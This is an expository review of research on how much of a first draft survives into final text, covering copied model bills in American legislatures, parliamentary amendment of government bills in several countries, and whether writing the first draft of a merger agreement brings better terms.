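Local alignment finds a lot of boilerplate. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, used it to find where parts of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health care law, had appeared in earlier bills. They read 3,400 matches from the stronger half. Only about 16% contained a shared policy idea, and the largest group was boilerplate, such as standard clauses that require a report. To discount boilerplate, Linder and colleagues lower the score of a passage whose vocabulary resembles that of many other matches.

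They then tested the adjusted scores in three ways. The first test used lists of related bills from the National Conference of State Legislatures, a nonpartisan body that assists lawmakers. Two bills with a score above 100 were very likely to be on the same list, but most pairs on the same list scored far lower. On a summary measure that accounts for both false matches and missed matches, where 1 is perfect, local alignment scored 0.17, comparing vocabulary alone scored 0.15, and random guessing scored 0.06.

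In the second test, pairs of states shared more text, by 0.44 standard deviations, when one had a record of adopting the other's policies. In the third, pairs of bills were more likely to have very high scores when their sponsors had similar ideologies, though ideology made little difference to the typical score. Together, the tests support using a high score as evidence that two bills propose similar policies. A low score is almost no evidence that they differ, because legislators can write the same policy in other words. DSSG acknowledges that its tool misses bills rewritten to avoid detection.

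A match also doesn't establish who copied whom. Wilkerson and colleagues warn that a law may resemble an earlier bill because the bill's sponsor borrowed from a draft of the law. Both may also come from a third text. About two dozen American states passed "Stand Your Ground" laws on self-defense in similar language, and *Researchers unmask lobbyists' model legislation* (Newman, 2016) traces them to a single model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that writes bills for state legislators. Someone who compared only two of the state laws might have concluded that one state had copied the other. With AI drafts the order is usually clear, but the AI and the approver may both have worked from the same template.

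### When a few words carry the decision

Gava and colleagues reproduce a Swiss bill about a parliamentary oversight body whose permission the government would need before opening certain inquiries. If there was disagreement over whether an inquiry needed permission, the draft required the body to decide unanimously, which would have let one member block a ruling. The final law prevents this by requiring a two-thirds majority instead. After the software removes common words, only one of the 66 remaining words, "unanimité", expresses the unanimity rule. Parliament also changed other parts of the bill, and the instructions for the human coders give it as a typical example of a medium change.

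The cleaning step can hide a reversal. Another paragraph of the same bill states that an investigation by the oversight body does not prevent court proceedings. The software reduces the French "n'empêche pas" ("does not prevent") to "empêche" ("prevents"), so the index would have recorded no change there if parliament had struck out the negation. The software also removes numerals, so it would miss a change in a sum of money written in figures. Such cases seem to matter little for overall measurements of Swiss lawmaking, because versions of the index that keep the numbers or the common words have correlations of 0.96 and 0.98 with the original. They could matter more for a single permit or fine, where the number may be the whole decision.

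Hermansson and Cross assume that larger amendments matter more, with negations and altered numbers as the main exceptions. They defend this assumption for legislation, where politicians fight over exact wording and small changes are hard to get through. The assumption is much weaker for a letter or a patient message, which an approver can rephrase at will. It also fails for some kinds of legislation. Members of Congress introduce hundreds of nearly identical bills to suspend import duties, and according to Wilkerson and colleagues, two of them may differ only in a few characters that give the thickness of a textile fiber.

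Checking whether the draft's decisions survive therefore requires a separate measurement, in which someone lists what the draft decides, such as the verdict, the amount, the deadline and who must act, and compares each item with the final text. People also make mistakes when they do this. Hermansson and Cross reread the 100 articles of European law on which their software and the human coders disagreed most. In 31 of them, the coders had counted a small change of wording as an amendment, and in 15, the software had detected a substantive change that the coders had missed.

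Language models may make such checks practical for large collections. In *Large Language Models for Text Reuse*, Rodilla Lázaro and Casas are developing a method for about 93,000 amendments in the Spanish parliament. Text matching fails on amendments that only name an article to delete, because they don't quote the text to be deleted. The researchers have more than 5,000 hand-coded amendments for testing the method.

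## How much of a bill's first draft survives into law?

Researchers have studied how much of a bill's draft survives in two settings. In American statehouses, an interest group or other body writes a model bill in advance, and a legislator can introduce it under their own name. In parliamentary systems, a ministry usually writes the bill, and parliament then decides what to change. Legislators act as approvers in both settings, but the percentages from the two are not comparable, because studies of model bills begin by searching for copies, while studies of government bills follow a large set of bills from one stage to the next, including those that nobody changed.

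### From a model bill to an introduced bill

In 2019, *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, published the results of a two-year search for copied bills. The two newspapers compared known model bills with nearly 1 million bills from Congress and all 50 states. They found at least 10,000 bills, about 1% of the total, that legislators had copied almost entirely. More than 2,100 of these became law.

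According to the Center for Public Integrity, a dozen reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills from interest groups' websites, news coverage and lobbyists. Software then compared each model with bills that shared a keyword, such as "guns", and scored any pair that also shared a run of six words. The score, out of 100, depended on the length of the longest shared passage and the number of shared runs of at least five and at least ten words. The newspapers counted only bills that scored 80 or more, but estimated that another 10,000 lower-scoring bills were probably also copies, with less of the model's text.

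Much of the model text survives in the 10,000 bills because the newspapers set the cut-off at 80, so the investigation doesn't show how much of a typical model bill a legislator keeps.

Much of the academic research concerns the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings companies and mostly Republican state legislators together to write conservative, pro-business model bills. In *ALEC's Influence over Lawmaking in State Legislatures* (Brookings, 2013), Jackman searched state bills from 2011 and 2012 for wording from 169 ALEC models that a watchdog website had listed as the most significant, and found 132 bills in 34 states, 12 of which became law. ALEC has claimed far more, counting 826 introductions and 115 new laws in 2009 alone, according to *Who Passes Business's “Model Bills”?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014).

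The newspapers' totals fall in between. According to the Center for Public Integrity's breakdown by group, the newspapers found nearly 2,900 copies of ALEC model bills over almost nine years, or about 330 a year.

| Count | Years | Bills introduced | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC's own claim | 2009 | 826 | 115 | 14% |
| Jackman, 169 ALEC models | 2011–2012 | 132 | 12 | 9% |
| Newspapers, ALEC models | 2010–2018 | nearly 2,900 | over 600 | 21% |
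| Newspapers, Council of State Governments models | 2010–2018 | over 4,300 | 950 | 22% |
| Newspapers, all models | 2010–2018 | at least 10,000 | over 2,100 | 21% |

Different definitions of a copy probably explain much of the disagreement. Jackman's search covered a small share of ALEC's models and would have missed reworded bills. The newspapers used 1,120 ALEC models but required a close match. ALEC could count bills that shared only an idea with its model, and it had a reason to count generously, because it advertised its record to companies as a good investment.

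Jackman considered 9% a high success rate for ALEC's bills because Congress at the time passed less than 2% of its bills. But Congress is a poor comparison, since state legislatures generally pass a much larger share of their bills. A fair test would compare ALEC's bills with others on similar subjects in the same legislature and year. Even then, a higher rate might only mean that legislators pick model bills they expect to pass.

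Model bills from the Council of State Governments, a nonpartisan body that gives states research and policy guidance, became law about as often as ALEC's. This suggests that corporate backing isn't necessary for about 20% of model bills to become law, although the council's models may cover less controversial subjects.

### What a search for copies leaves out

A search for copies finds only the model bills that legislators used, so it can't show how often model bills succeed. Measuring that would require tracking all model bills, including those no legislator used.

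Jackman's figures allow a rough estimate of how many model bills had no match. The five most popular ALEC models account for 60 of the 132 bills, which leaves 72 bills for the other 164 models. If each bill followed one model, at least 92 of ALEC's 169 most significant models, or more than half, had no match that the search could detect. The most popular model, on immigration enforcement, reached 23 states, but only Alabama passed it.

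The newspapers' list of model bills was also incomplete, because many groups keep theirs private. The Center for Public Integrity tried to get around this by looking for identical phrases in bills from different states and tracing their source. The National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills* describes one bill found this way, which let used-car dealers sell recalled cars if they disclosed the recall somewhere in the sales paperwork. A trade association for car dealers had written it. Versions had appeared in 11 states, and two had adopted it.

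Legislators can also reword a model bill, and a search may then miss it. Tommy Thompson, who later became governor of Wisconsin, recalled taking ideas home from ALEC meetings as a legislator. According to Hertel-Fernandez, Thompson said he would "disguise them a little bit" and declare them his own.

Enactment rates can understate a model bill's influence, because its ideas can become policy even when the bill fails. In 2017, the office of Robin Vos, the speaker of Wisconsin's lower house, sent the legislature's lawyers a model bill on campus speech and asked them to draft it "as stated". The bill failed, but the Center for Public Integrity reports that Wisconsin adopted its ideas in new university rules.

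Other researchers avoid some of these problems by collecting all the laws on one subject, whether or not they match a model bill. Jansa and Garrett (2015), in *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, did this for limits on insurance coverage for abortion and for "Stand Your Ground" laws on self-defense. They used cosine similarity, which compares how often each word appears in two texts and ignores word order. Some states had borrowed heavily from a model bill, while others had written more original laws. For both policies, the interest group's model bill was the most central text in a network that linked each law to the text it most resembled.

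Oklahoma's 2011 self-defense law had a similarity score of 0.948 when compared with ALEC's model bill, and whole passages are identical. But Oklahoma also extended the law to business owners, which changed who may use deadly force and where, yet hardly affected the score.

ALEC's task force based its model on a law that Florida had passed a few months earlier, in 2005, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Two ALEC members had sponsored the Florida law, and the National Rifle Association had pushed for it. The text spread to other states through the model, but its main decisions were already in Florida's law, so the model was not the first draft of this policy either.

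### Who copies, and does it matter?

Hertel-Fernandez examined which states passed ALEC's model bills, using a leaked ALEC document that credited them with 231 state laws in 1995. The median state had passed three. Hertel-Fernandez combined this document with a survey from the same year on how state legislators spent their time, and estimated that a state would pass 14 ALEC bills if its legislators spent the least time on policy, relative to campaigning and constituents' problems, and about two if they spent the most.

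Ideology mattered too, with eight ALEC bills for the most conservative state and three for the most liberal. The two factors also seemed to reinforce each other. In the most conservative state, moving from the most to the least professional legislature (a measure of salaries, resources and the length of sessions) added 11 ALEC bills. In the most liberal state it added three, a difference that could be due to chance. In an analysis of individual legislators in ten states, conservatives and junior members without leadership posts were also more likely to propose ALEC bills.

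These results fit two of the explanations for why reviewers leave drafts alone. A legislator without time or staff would find it hard to write a replacement, and a conservative legislator has some reason to trust a conservative drafter. Together, these two conditions predict the most copying.

But the evidence on resources is mixed. Jansa and Garrett mention research by Mary Kroeger, who found that legislators with more experience and more resources were more likely to introduce ALEC model bills. Kroeger detected copies by comparing texts, while Hertel-Fernandez relied on ALEC's own list, so they may have identified different bills. Both found more copying among conservatives.

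Some legislators put their names on bills without reading them. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, had sponsored 72 bills that the newspapers identified as copies, more than any other state legislator, and 13 became law. Murt was the main sponsor of only one and co-sponsored the rest. Pennsylvania's House members recruit co-sponsors with short memos that summarize a bill but leave out its wording and its author. After learning more, Murt told reporters he would reconsider his support for two of the bills, including one that protected a company from asbestos claims.

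The newspapers interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Half knew they had sponsored a model bill. Twenty did not know where their bill came from or said they had written at least part of it, and five insisted the bill was their own work despite several near-verbatim passages. Sponsors' accounts of who wrote a bill are therefore not very reliable.

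None of these counts measures the effect of the draft, because a legislator might have introduced a similar bill anyway. The interviews offer only hints. Joe Haveman, a Michigan state senator, sponsored a bill to shield the same company, which was not based in Michigan, after a lobbyist approached him with a draft. Haveman agreed with the bill and saw it as a matter of fairness, but said he had no passion for the issue: "Somebody targeted me, and I had to do it." He probably would not have sponsored a bill without the lobbyist's draft. A legislator who already wants a policy, however, may use a model bill only to save a few weeks of drafting.

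Most of the sponsors interviewed defended copying or had no opinion on it. Debbie Lesko, who introduced 31 copied bills in Arizona, told reporters that a legislator who likes an idea from another state can adapt the text "instead of reinventing the wheel". Allison Anderman, a lawyer at a gun-control group, said that all laws are written this way. Pennsylvania's nonpartisan drafting office often copies from model bills. Some model bills have made it easier for members of the military to vote or increased the penalties for human trafficking. Copying a well-drafted text can also help a small legislature avoid drafting mistakes.

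That defense assumes the legislator understands what the text does. Jerry Sonnenberg said he introduced ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act in Colorado because transparency helps consumers. But the bill required people with an asbestos-related cancer to seek money from a compensation trust before suing a company, a process that could take up to a year. Many patients die within a year of diagnosis. Sonnenberg had an expert witness explain the bill and did not know the witness worked for a business lobby. Colorado rejected the bill twice, but legislators introduced it in at least 32 states, and 12 of them made it law.

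Jansa and Garrett raise a different objection. Americans often call the states "laboratories of democracy" because each can try its own policy and learn from the others. If many states pass the same model bill, they run fewer experiments, even if every sponsor has read and understood it.

### What parliaments change in government bills

Government bills are better suited to measuring survival because researchers can include those that parliament did not change. Gava and colleagues included such bills when they studied about 1,700 Swiss bills from 1995 to 2015, using their index of word pairs, which runs from 0 (identical texts) to 1. They found that parliament modified 38% of the bills. Earlier researchers who sorted Swiss bills by hand found that it modified about 40% during short periods between the 1970s and the 2010s.

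The index averaged 0.22, with a median of 0.18. These figures presumably describe only the modified bills, since the median for all bills would be zero if parliament had left 62% of them unchanged. On that reading, the average across all bills is about 0.08 (0.38 × 0.22).

An index of 0.22 does not mean that parliament removed 22% of the draft. If it added as many word pairs as it removed, the draft's text survival is

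2 × (1 − index) / (2 − index) = 2 × 0.78 / 1.78 = 88%

If parliament only removed text, 78% of the draft survived, and if it only added text, all of it did. So even among modified bills, most of the government's wording usually became law.

Decisions probably also survived at a high rate, because bills that score near the median seldom have changes that human coders would call more than minor.

The scores varied widely, though. Twenty bills, just over 1%, scored above 0.8. In one of them, parliament added 300 million francs a year to promote rail freight. It also cut the part on asylum and foreigners from a bill to reduce the budget, and it struck out most of a bill on withholding tax and asked the government for a new proposal.

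Swiss members of parliament are part-time politicians with few resources, so they can't rework every bill. Gava and colleagues expected them to concentrate on certain bills, and found that parliament made larger changes to those that were subject to a referendum, ranked high on the parliamentary agenda, or attracted media attention.

All three conditions make a member's effort more worthwhile. A bill that voters can reject has to satisfy people outside parliament, and a flaw in it could become the opposing campaign's main argument. Parliament considers a bill important if it places it high on the agenda. When the media cover a bill, members get credit for improving it and blame for mistakes. But Gava and colleagues could not assign these conditions at random. Bills subject to a referendum also tend to carry more legal weight, and journalists may cover a bill because members are already fighting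 over it.

Treaties changed less than domestic law, probably because parliament can't rewrite a text that another country has already agreed to. Bills that began in parliament changed more than those from the government. Approaching elections and coalition politics made no clear difference.

Findings from Hungary are similar. In *Powerful Legislature or Rubber Stamper?*, Molnár and Sebok (2019) compared 3,690 bills from 1994 to 2018 with the resulting laws. In their preliminary results, parliament changed treaty bills less than other bills, and changed bills from committees and individual members more than the government's. The amount of change also varied considerably between parliamentary terms, while several measures of party politics had no significant effect.

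Even China's National People's Congress, which has a reputation as a rubber stamp, revises bills. In 167 bills that the congress or its standing committee passed between 2008 and 2022, the amount of change was moderately high and varied noticeably between bills. As in Switzerland, attention seems to matter, since bills changed more when the Communist Party or the public took an interest in the subject.

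Hermansson and Cross tested their software on 20 European Union laws, which averaged about 26 substantive amendments each. The sample is too small to give a typical figure, but it shows that legislators can make many decisions of their own within a text someone else wrote.

Comparing two versions of a bill also misses scrutiny that doesn't change the text. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, the opposition proposes amendments that hardly ever pass. Its members may have read the bill more closely than anyone else, but the final text contains no sign of their work.

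### Revision before parliament sees the bill

If a bill passes through parliament almost unchanged, other people may have revised it before it arrived. Researchers can check this in the Czech Republic, where the government has kept a public database of earlier drafts since 2009. A ministry first circulates a preliminary version, and other ministries send from a few dozen to thousands of comments. The ministry revises the text as it sees fit and formally presents it to the government. A council of experts and civil servants may then review it, and the ministry can keep amending it until the cabinet votes, which happens before parliament receives the bill.

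Between 2010 and 2016, the median bill changed by 22% inside government and by 9% in parliament, on an index much like the Swiss one. If a bill undergoes both median changes, additions equal removals at each stage, and parliament cuts old and new text at the same rate, then parliament keeps about 95% of the bill it receives. The final law keeps about 84% of the ministry's preliminary draft, and three quarters of the loss happens before the bill reaches parliament.

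A count that starts at the public bill leaves out all of that earlier revision. Counting from an AI draft has the same problem if staff have already spent weeks correcting the template or the model's instructions.

Czech bills varied widely in how much they changed, which the medians don't show. In the cabinet stage, from a bill's formal presentation to the cabinet's vote, the mean change was about three times the median because ministries rewrote some bills almost completely. The figures also exclude drafts that never got through the cabinet, much like the commission proposals that Swedish governments dropped.

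Among the 427 Czech bills, the best predictor of how much a bill changed inside government was how often the expert council had discussed it. The council took up about 40% of bills, and probably chose the ones with legal problems or other controversies. There was only partial support for the idea that most changes come from rival coalition parties, which have reason to check each other's ministers. The distance between the minister's party and the coalition's average position had no effect on its own. Bills changed less when their subject mattered a lot to the other parties, perhaps because ministries resist changes to important bills and concede points on minor ones.

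Czech bills that ministries had changed heavily at the preliminary stage also changed more at the cabinet stage. In Switzerland, parliament was more likely to rewrite bills that had gone through more consultation beforehand. These patterns could mean that drafters were poor at anticipating objections, or that controversial subjects led to both more consultation and more amendments. The Swiss analysis had no measure of how controversial a bill was at the start. Anticipation may still have prevented even larger changes.

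The timeline of Swiss bills also suggests that much of the work comes early. Bills from the 1995 to 1999 parliamentary term spent an average of 35 months in the stages before parliament and 12 months in parliament. A formal consultation normally takes three months, but bills that had one took 26 months longer overall, after accounting for other factors. Officials apparently spent most of the extra time preparing the consultation, reviewing the responses and settling the final text.

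Even within parliament, much of the revision takes place before the main debate. Swiss committees examine a bill behind closed doors and recommend changes. When committee members disagreed, the larger chamber sided with the committee's majority in 87% of votes between 1996 and 2018. Counting only the changes made to the committee's version would therefore greatly understate how much parliament as a whole revises bills.

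Counting changes only from the public bill can also understate how much of the first draft survives. Suppose a ministry's first draft requires factories to undergo a safety inspection every year. Other ministries object, and the government changes this to every three years before publishing the bill. Parliament then changes it back. A comparison with the public bill would show an important amendment, even though it restored the first draft's requirement.

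Jiang studied 45 bills from the Chinese executive between 2008 and 2023 and found a consistent pattern of "reversions", in which the legislature overrode changes that the executive had approved. Reversions were most common in bills on health, safety and the environment, and often concerned a law's scope, its system of regulation or who was legally liable. Jiang concludes that parts of the state continue to monitor one another and negotiate in the legislature. In the Czech Republic, too, some provisions that changed early on later returned to their original wording, so adding up the changes at each stage overstates how much the final law differs from the first draft.

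Government agencies write most Chinese bills, and according to NPC Observer's *Analysis of 13th NPCSC Legislative Plan Pt. 2* (2020), they try to write their own interests into law. When the Ministry of Finance drafted an amendment to the Budget Law, it deleted a provision that put the central bank in charge of managing the national treasury. The deletion effectively gave that power to the ministry, and experts objected. Reviewers can easily overlook such a deletion in a long bill.

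Important decisions can come before any draft exists. *Patterns of Legislative Agenda Setting* (Capaul, 2024) uses 15 Swiss cases and about 30 interviews to study how an issue becomes a formal mandate to write a law. The mandate sets out aims and policy options, and sometimes gives precise suggestions for the text. Capaul found that officials and parliamentary committees negotiate over which issues to take up and which options the draft should consider. A committee that gets what it wants at this stage has no reason to amend the bill later, so comparing the draft with the law would not reveal its influence.

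## Does writing the first draft of a contract bring better terms?

Evidence from company mergers suggests that writing the first draft brings a small advantage, though the advantage is less certain and harder to explain than many lawyers assume. The buyer's lawyers write the first draft in some mergers and the seller's lawyers do in others, which makes it easier to compare outcomes than it is with legislation. When a government introduces a bill, nobody sees how the law would have turned out if the opposition had drafted it. Both sides of a merger have to sign the final agreement, so each must approve what the other drafts.

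### How deal lawyers work

Lawyers rarely write a contract from scratch. They look for good clauses in earlier contracts and adapt them, according to *ACORD* (2025), which presents a collection of contract clauses for testing search tools. In a merger, one side's law firm starts from a precedent, such as its last agreement for the same client, its most similar recent deal, or a text that the client's financial adviser recommends. The lawyers adapt it to the new deal and make it favor their client, asking for more than they expect to get. Many firms have buyer-friendly and seller-friendly versions of the same clauses for this purpose. The other side's lawyers send the draft back with their changes marked, and the two firms exchange marked-up versions until both clients sign.

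Anderson and Manns (2016) explain in *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements* that the seller's lawyers may negotiate any point of substance in a buyer's draft, but that replacing the draft's basic form is considered bad manners.

Lawyers therefore like to write the first draft. Badawi and de Fontenay quote a partner at one of the top five American law firms, who advised in 2017, "Always grab the pen." Some very experienced clients seem to agree. Banks' lawyers used to routinely draft the documents for large corporate loans, but the biggest private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money, have used their bargaining power to take over that job. As a result, banks such as JP Morgan and Citibank may have to work from an unfamiliar text.

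Some economists expect bargaining to produce the same terms whoever writes the first draft, so they would consider the effort to write it wasted. Suppose a clause is worth $10 to one side and costs the other $6. Both gain if they include it and adjust the price by $8 in the second side's favor, so it should end up in the contract even if the first draft left it out. If the clause were worth only $3 to one side and cost the other $4, it should be removed even if the first draft contained it. The stronger side would use its power to get a better price rather than better clauses. On this view, when most of a first draft survives, it is because the lawyers chose a suitable precedent to work from.

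In large mergers, the two sides often fix the price before their lawyers start on the other terms, and it is then hard to pay for a clause by adjusting the price. Large mergers should otherwise suit this theory, because the companies are rich and well advised, and negotiating costs very little compared with the price.

### What the drafter gains

Badawi and de Fontenay collected 842 agreements to buy American public companies, signed between 2007 and 2016. Before shareholders vote on a merger, the company for sale usually sends them a history of the negotiations, and most of these histories state whose lawyers wrote the first draft. Sellers wrote the first draft of half the agreements, although the conventional wisdom was that buyers nearly always did.

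Who wrote the first draft depended mainly on how the company was sold. The seller wrote it in 90% of auctions, and the buyer wrote it in 79% of sales without an auction. In an auction, the seller sends the same draft to all the bidders, who return it with their changes, so it can easily compare the bids.

The study looks at four terms, all of which deal with the risk that a merger falls through between signing and completion, a period that can last more than a year:

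- The termination fee is what the seller pays the buyer for backing out, for example to accept a better offer.
- The reverse termination fee is what the buyer pays the seller for failing to complete the deal, for example because a loan fell through.
- The go-shop period is the time after signing in which the seller may look for a higher bid. Most agreements don't have one.
- The material adverse change (MAC) clause lets the buyer leave without paying anything if the seller's business suffers serious harm before completion. A long list of exceptions, such as recessions and wars, narrows that right.

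MAC clauses are harder to compare than fees or days because they can run to 800 words, so Badawi and de Fontenay used software to search each clause for 26 standard components. Their index adds a point for each of the 22 components that favor the seller and subtracts a point for each of the four that favor the buyer. The average agreement scored 11.4. The index is crude because it counts an exception for recessions the same as one for changes in accounting rules, which is probably worth much less.

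The deals that sellers draft may differ from those that buyers draft. To make the comparison fairer, Badawi and de Fontenay took 88 seller-drafted deals that involved no auction and matched each with two similar buyer-drafted deals, for a total of 264. They matched the deals on size, industry, form of payment, type of buyer, governing law and premium (how far the price exceeded the company's recent share price). They made a similar comparison for auctions, leaving out private equity buyers, who almost never drafted.

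The table gives their estimates of how the terms change when the seller writes the first draft, after adjusting for these factors and the year. The third column divides each estimate by the term's standard deviation among all 488 deals without an auction, so that the four estimates can be compared.

| Term | No auction | In standard deviations | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination fee (% of deal value) | 0.17 points lower | 0.14 | 0.03 points lower |
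| Reverse termination fee (% of deal value) | 0.62 points higher | 0.24 | 0.20 points higher |
| Go-shop period | 3.6 days longer* | 0.27 | too rare to compare |
| MAC index | 0.66 points higher* | 0.26 | 0.77 points higher |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Every estimate favors the drafter, but only two are statistically significant, both in deals without an auction. The MAC result equals two extra seller-friendly exceptions in every three agreements, but it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 1.3 points.

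Only 65 of the 488 deals without an auction had a go-shop period, and it lasted 37 days on average. The average increase of 3.6 days when sellers draft could therefore mean that about one more agreement in ten had a go-shop period. It probably doesn't mean that each seller who drafts gets three or four more days.

### Does the wording of a MAC clause matter?

A better material adverse change (MAC) clause is valuable only if courts pay attention to differences in wording. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many of the biggest merger disputes, first let a buyer out of a merger under such a clause in 2018, when it found that Akorn, a drug company, had suffered a material adverse change after agreeing to a $4.75 billion sale. The court went through the clause's exceptions one by one and suggested that the result might have been different if the agreement had contained an exception for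 problems the seller had already disclosed. Only 14% of the agreements that Badawi and de Fontenay checked had that exception.

A clause can also change what a party pays even if no court rules on it. Jennejohn and colleagues describe the 2019 agreement by LVMH, the French luxury group, to buy the jeweler Tiffany for $16.2 billion. LVMH tried to back out when the pandemic closed shops. The agreement listed exceptions for several natural and political disasters but none for a public health crisis, and LVMH argued that the omission was deliberate. The companies settled, and Tiffany's price fell by about half a billion dollars.

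These cases aren't typical. *Merger Deal Tightness* (Lee and Yerramilli, 2025) offers broader evidence. It scored merger agreements on how firmly they bind the buyer, partly by counting exceptions to the material adverse change (MAC) clause. Buyers with tighter agreements were more likely to complete the deal and less likely to obtain a price cut. But lawyers may write tighter agreements for deals that were safer to begin with.

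Badawi and de Fontenay tentatively conclude that the wording matters. If it doesn't, the result would mean that the drafter's lawyers are spending their client's money on polishing a clause that makes no difference, and that the other side's lawyers are right to leave it alone.

### Why would drafting help?

Badawi and de Fontenay favor the explanation that the side that didn't draft saves its effort for the terms its client will notice. Arguing over more terms slows the negotiation, which gives rival bidders a chance to appear and distracts the seller's managers from running the business. A client may also complain at once about a high fee but never mention a poor material adverse change (MAC) clause.

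They also think their results clearly rule out anchoring, which should have influenced the fees as well. Neither fee changed significantly.

That argument relies too heavily on the 5% threshold. Relative to its usual variation, the reverse termination fee changed about as much as the MAC clause did. Its estimate met the threshold before the adjustment for year and industry and narrowly missed it afterward. On a $1 billion deal, 0.62 percentage points is worth about $6 million to the seller.

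The termination fee moved less, but it was also more constrained. Courts can object if a fee is large enough to deter other bidders, and most fees are between 2% and 4% of the deal's value. The legal duties behind that limit do not apply to reverse termination fees, so lawyers were freer to negotiate those, and they may well have followed the draft. The data are consistent with anchoring but don't establish it as the reason.

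Companies often agree on the main points in a short document called a term sheet before anyone drafts the full agreement. If the fees were already in the term sheet, the first draft could not have influenced them. Badawi and de Fontenay reply that in auctions, where the bidders negotiate through the agreement itself, the fees didn't depend on who wrote the first draft either. But the buyer had drafted in only about 25 of the auction deals they compared, so the comparison could have missed even a fairly large effect. They had also expected competition between bidders to remove much of any advantage from drafting. Eric Talley, a law professor, wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in November 2025 that researchers still know surprisingly little about how term sheets shape negotiations.

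The most serious doubt is whether drafting caused the better terms. The first draft wasn't assigned at random, and the stronger side may insist on writing it, as private equity firms do with loans. Badawi and de Fontenay argue that a stronger side would have done better on all four terms. They also used the premium to measure the seller's power and found little connection between it and the terms. But they acknowledge that this measure is imperfect. A high premium may mean that the seller bargained well, or just that the company was worth a lot to that buyer.

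The evidence against skill as an explanation is stronger. The law firms with the most merger experience were not clearly more likely to write the first draft, and experience was not associated with better terms.

Matching can't remove differences that the data don't record. For example, a buyer desperate to sign before a rival appears may let the seller draft, because the seller has a text ready, and may also concede a generous MAC clause. The seller would then have written the draft and won the better clause, although drafting itself had no effect. This study is the best available evidence that drafting helps, but it can't establish the draft's effect the way choosing the drafter by lottery would.

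### Rewriting half the text

Neither side publishes the drafts it exchanges, so Badawi and de Fontenay could see only who wrote first and what both sides signed. Anderson and Manns instead looked for each agreement's precedent. They used edit distance to compare every pair of 12,407 merger agreements from 1994 to 2014, about 77 million pairs. Two random agreements are only about 20% similar. When a pair is much more similar than that, one was probably based, directly or indirectly, on the other.

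Agreements most often shared about half of their text with their precedent. Turning the precedent into the new agreement took a median of 21,866 word insertions and deletions, in documents of about 27,000 words. Replacing a word takes one of each, so if both documents were the same length, about 16,000 words of the precedent remained, or about 60%. The software dropped the 500 most common words to save computing time, which may explain why the first figure is lower.

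Anderson and Manns call this "editorial churning" and believe that much of it is cosmetic. Their best evidence comes from companies that buy one business after another. When the same client returns, the new agreement is on average more than 70% similar to the old one, even though the target is different. They argue that if a text can be reused with so few changes, the heavier editing in other deals can't all be necessary. They suspect that hourly billing gives lawyers little reason to stop editing.

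This is plausible, but Anderson and Manns didn't separate cosmetic edits from substantive ones. A repeat buyer may keep its text because it wants the same terms again, while a new client may want different ones. The edits also include all the changes lawyers made to adapt the precedent before the other side saw it, so they don't measure how much of the first draft survived.

Even so, if little of the first draft's wording survives in a merger agreement, that is weak evidence that the deal itself changed much. Two law firms can replace thousands of words and leave the deal almost the same.

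Lawyers don't seem to choose their precedents with great care. Outside commercial banking, only 28% of agreements followed a precedent from the same industry. Lawyers preferred recent deals, and the median precedent was just over a year old. They also preferred deals their own firm had worked on. Anderson and Manns could classify the buyer's law firm for 2,791 agreements, and 1,488 of these followed a precedent in which the same firm had also worked for the buyer. They suggest that a junior lawyer, told to find an example quickly, takes one that the firm already knows.

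Because each new agreement can serve as a precedent for the next, the edits accumulate. A form with blanks doesn't drift this way, because people fill in the names and prices and leave the rest alone. After ten generations, a merger agreement is hardly more similar to its original ancestor than to a random agreement. Anderson and Manns found family trees with many separate branches and little sign of a standard form, even within most large law firms.

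The American Bar Association published a model merger agreement in 2011 to provide a standard, after hundreds of lawyers had worked on it for more than 15 years. Anderson and Manns found only one agreement that was more than 50% similar to it. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of the agreements in their collection were older than the model, but it suggests that lawyers were slow to adopt it.

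### What lawyers edit when time is short

If reviewers leave text alone because they lack time, more of the draft should survive when they have less time. Badawi, de Fontenay and Nyarko tested this in *The Value of M&A Drafting* (2023), using 2,141 merger agreements from 2000 to 2020. News of a merger sometimes leaks before the companies announce it, so they have to finish the agreement in a hurry. The lawyers don't choose when this happens, so a leak is a bit like an experiment that suddenly cuts the time they have.

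The researchers grouped agreements that came from the same template and measured how far each clause departed from the shared wording. Lawyers had edited the agreements for leaked deals less than the others. This is good evidence that time affects how much of a template survives, but it falls short of an experiment because leaked deals may differ from the rest in other ways. For instance, a merger that more people know about is more likely to leak and may also be more complicated.

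Lawyers under pressure cut back on tailoring some clauses more than others. Litera's *How Do Drafters of M&A Agreements Value Individual Clauses?* (2023), a post by the company whose software picked out the clauses, quotes the paper's list. Lawyers still did the usual amount of tailoring on the MAC clause, the seller's promise to run the business normally until completion, and the rights to end the deal if another bidder appeared or regulators caused trouble. They left more routine clauses, such as the one on which state's law applies, closer to the template.

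This complicates the explanation of the drafter's advantage. If the side that didn't draft neglects the MAC clause to save time, lawyers in a rush should neglect it even more, but they protected it. Perhaps the drafter did most of the tailoring and the other side still accepted the result. Or perhaps both sides worked hard on the clause, but the second firm negotiated from the first firm's wording and reversed only part of its advantage. That would look a lot like anchoring. The study compares final agreements with templates, so it can't show which side made the edits.

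### Clauses that outlive their meaning

Saving time for the most important clauses causes problems if nobody ever gets round to the others. The law professors Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott described an extreme case in government bonds. These bonds usually contain a *pari passu* clause (Latin for "on an equal footing"), which promises that the bond will rank equally with the government's other debts. Lawyers copied the clause from bond to bond long after they had stopped agreeing on what it required. They also made small changes to it, so it became hard to tell whether a difference in wording was supposed to mean anything. Choi, Gulati and Scott call such a clause a "black hole".

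This loss of meaning can be expensive. In 2012, American courts held that the clause barred Argentina from paying most of its bondholders unless it also paid a group of investors who had refused a reduced settlement.

Standard paragraphs in merger agreements also change as lawyers reuse them. A lawyer adds a phrase to suit one deal, and the next lawyer copies it along with everything else. After a few rounds of this, two paragraphs that began as the same text may share little wording. Anderson and Manns also found that lawyers accidentally left details of earlier deals in new agreements.

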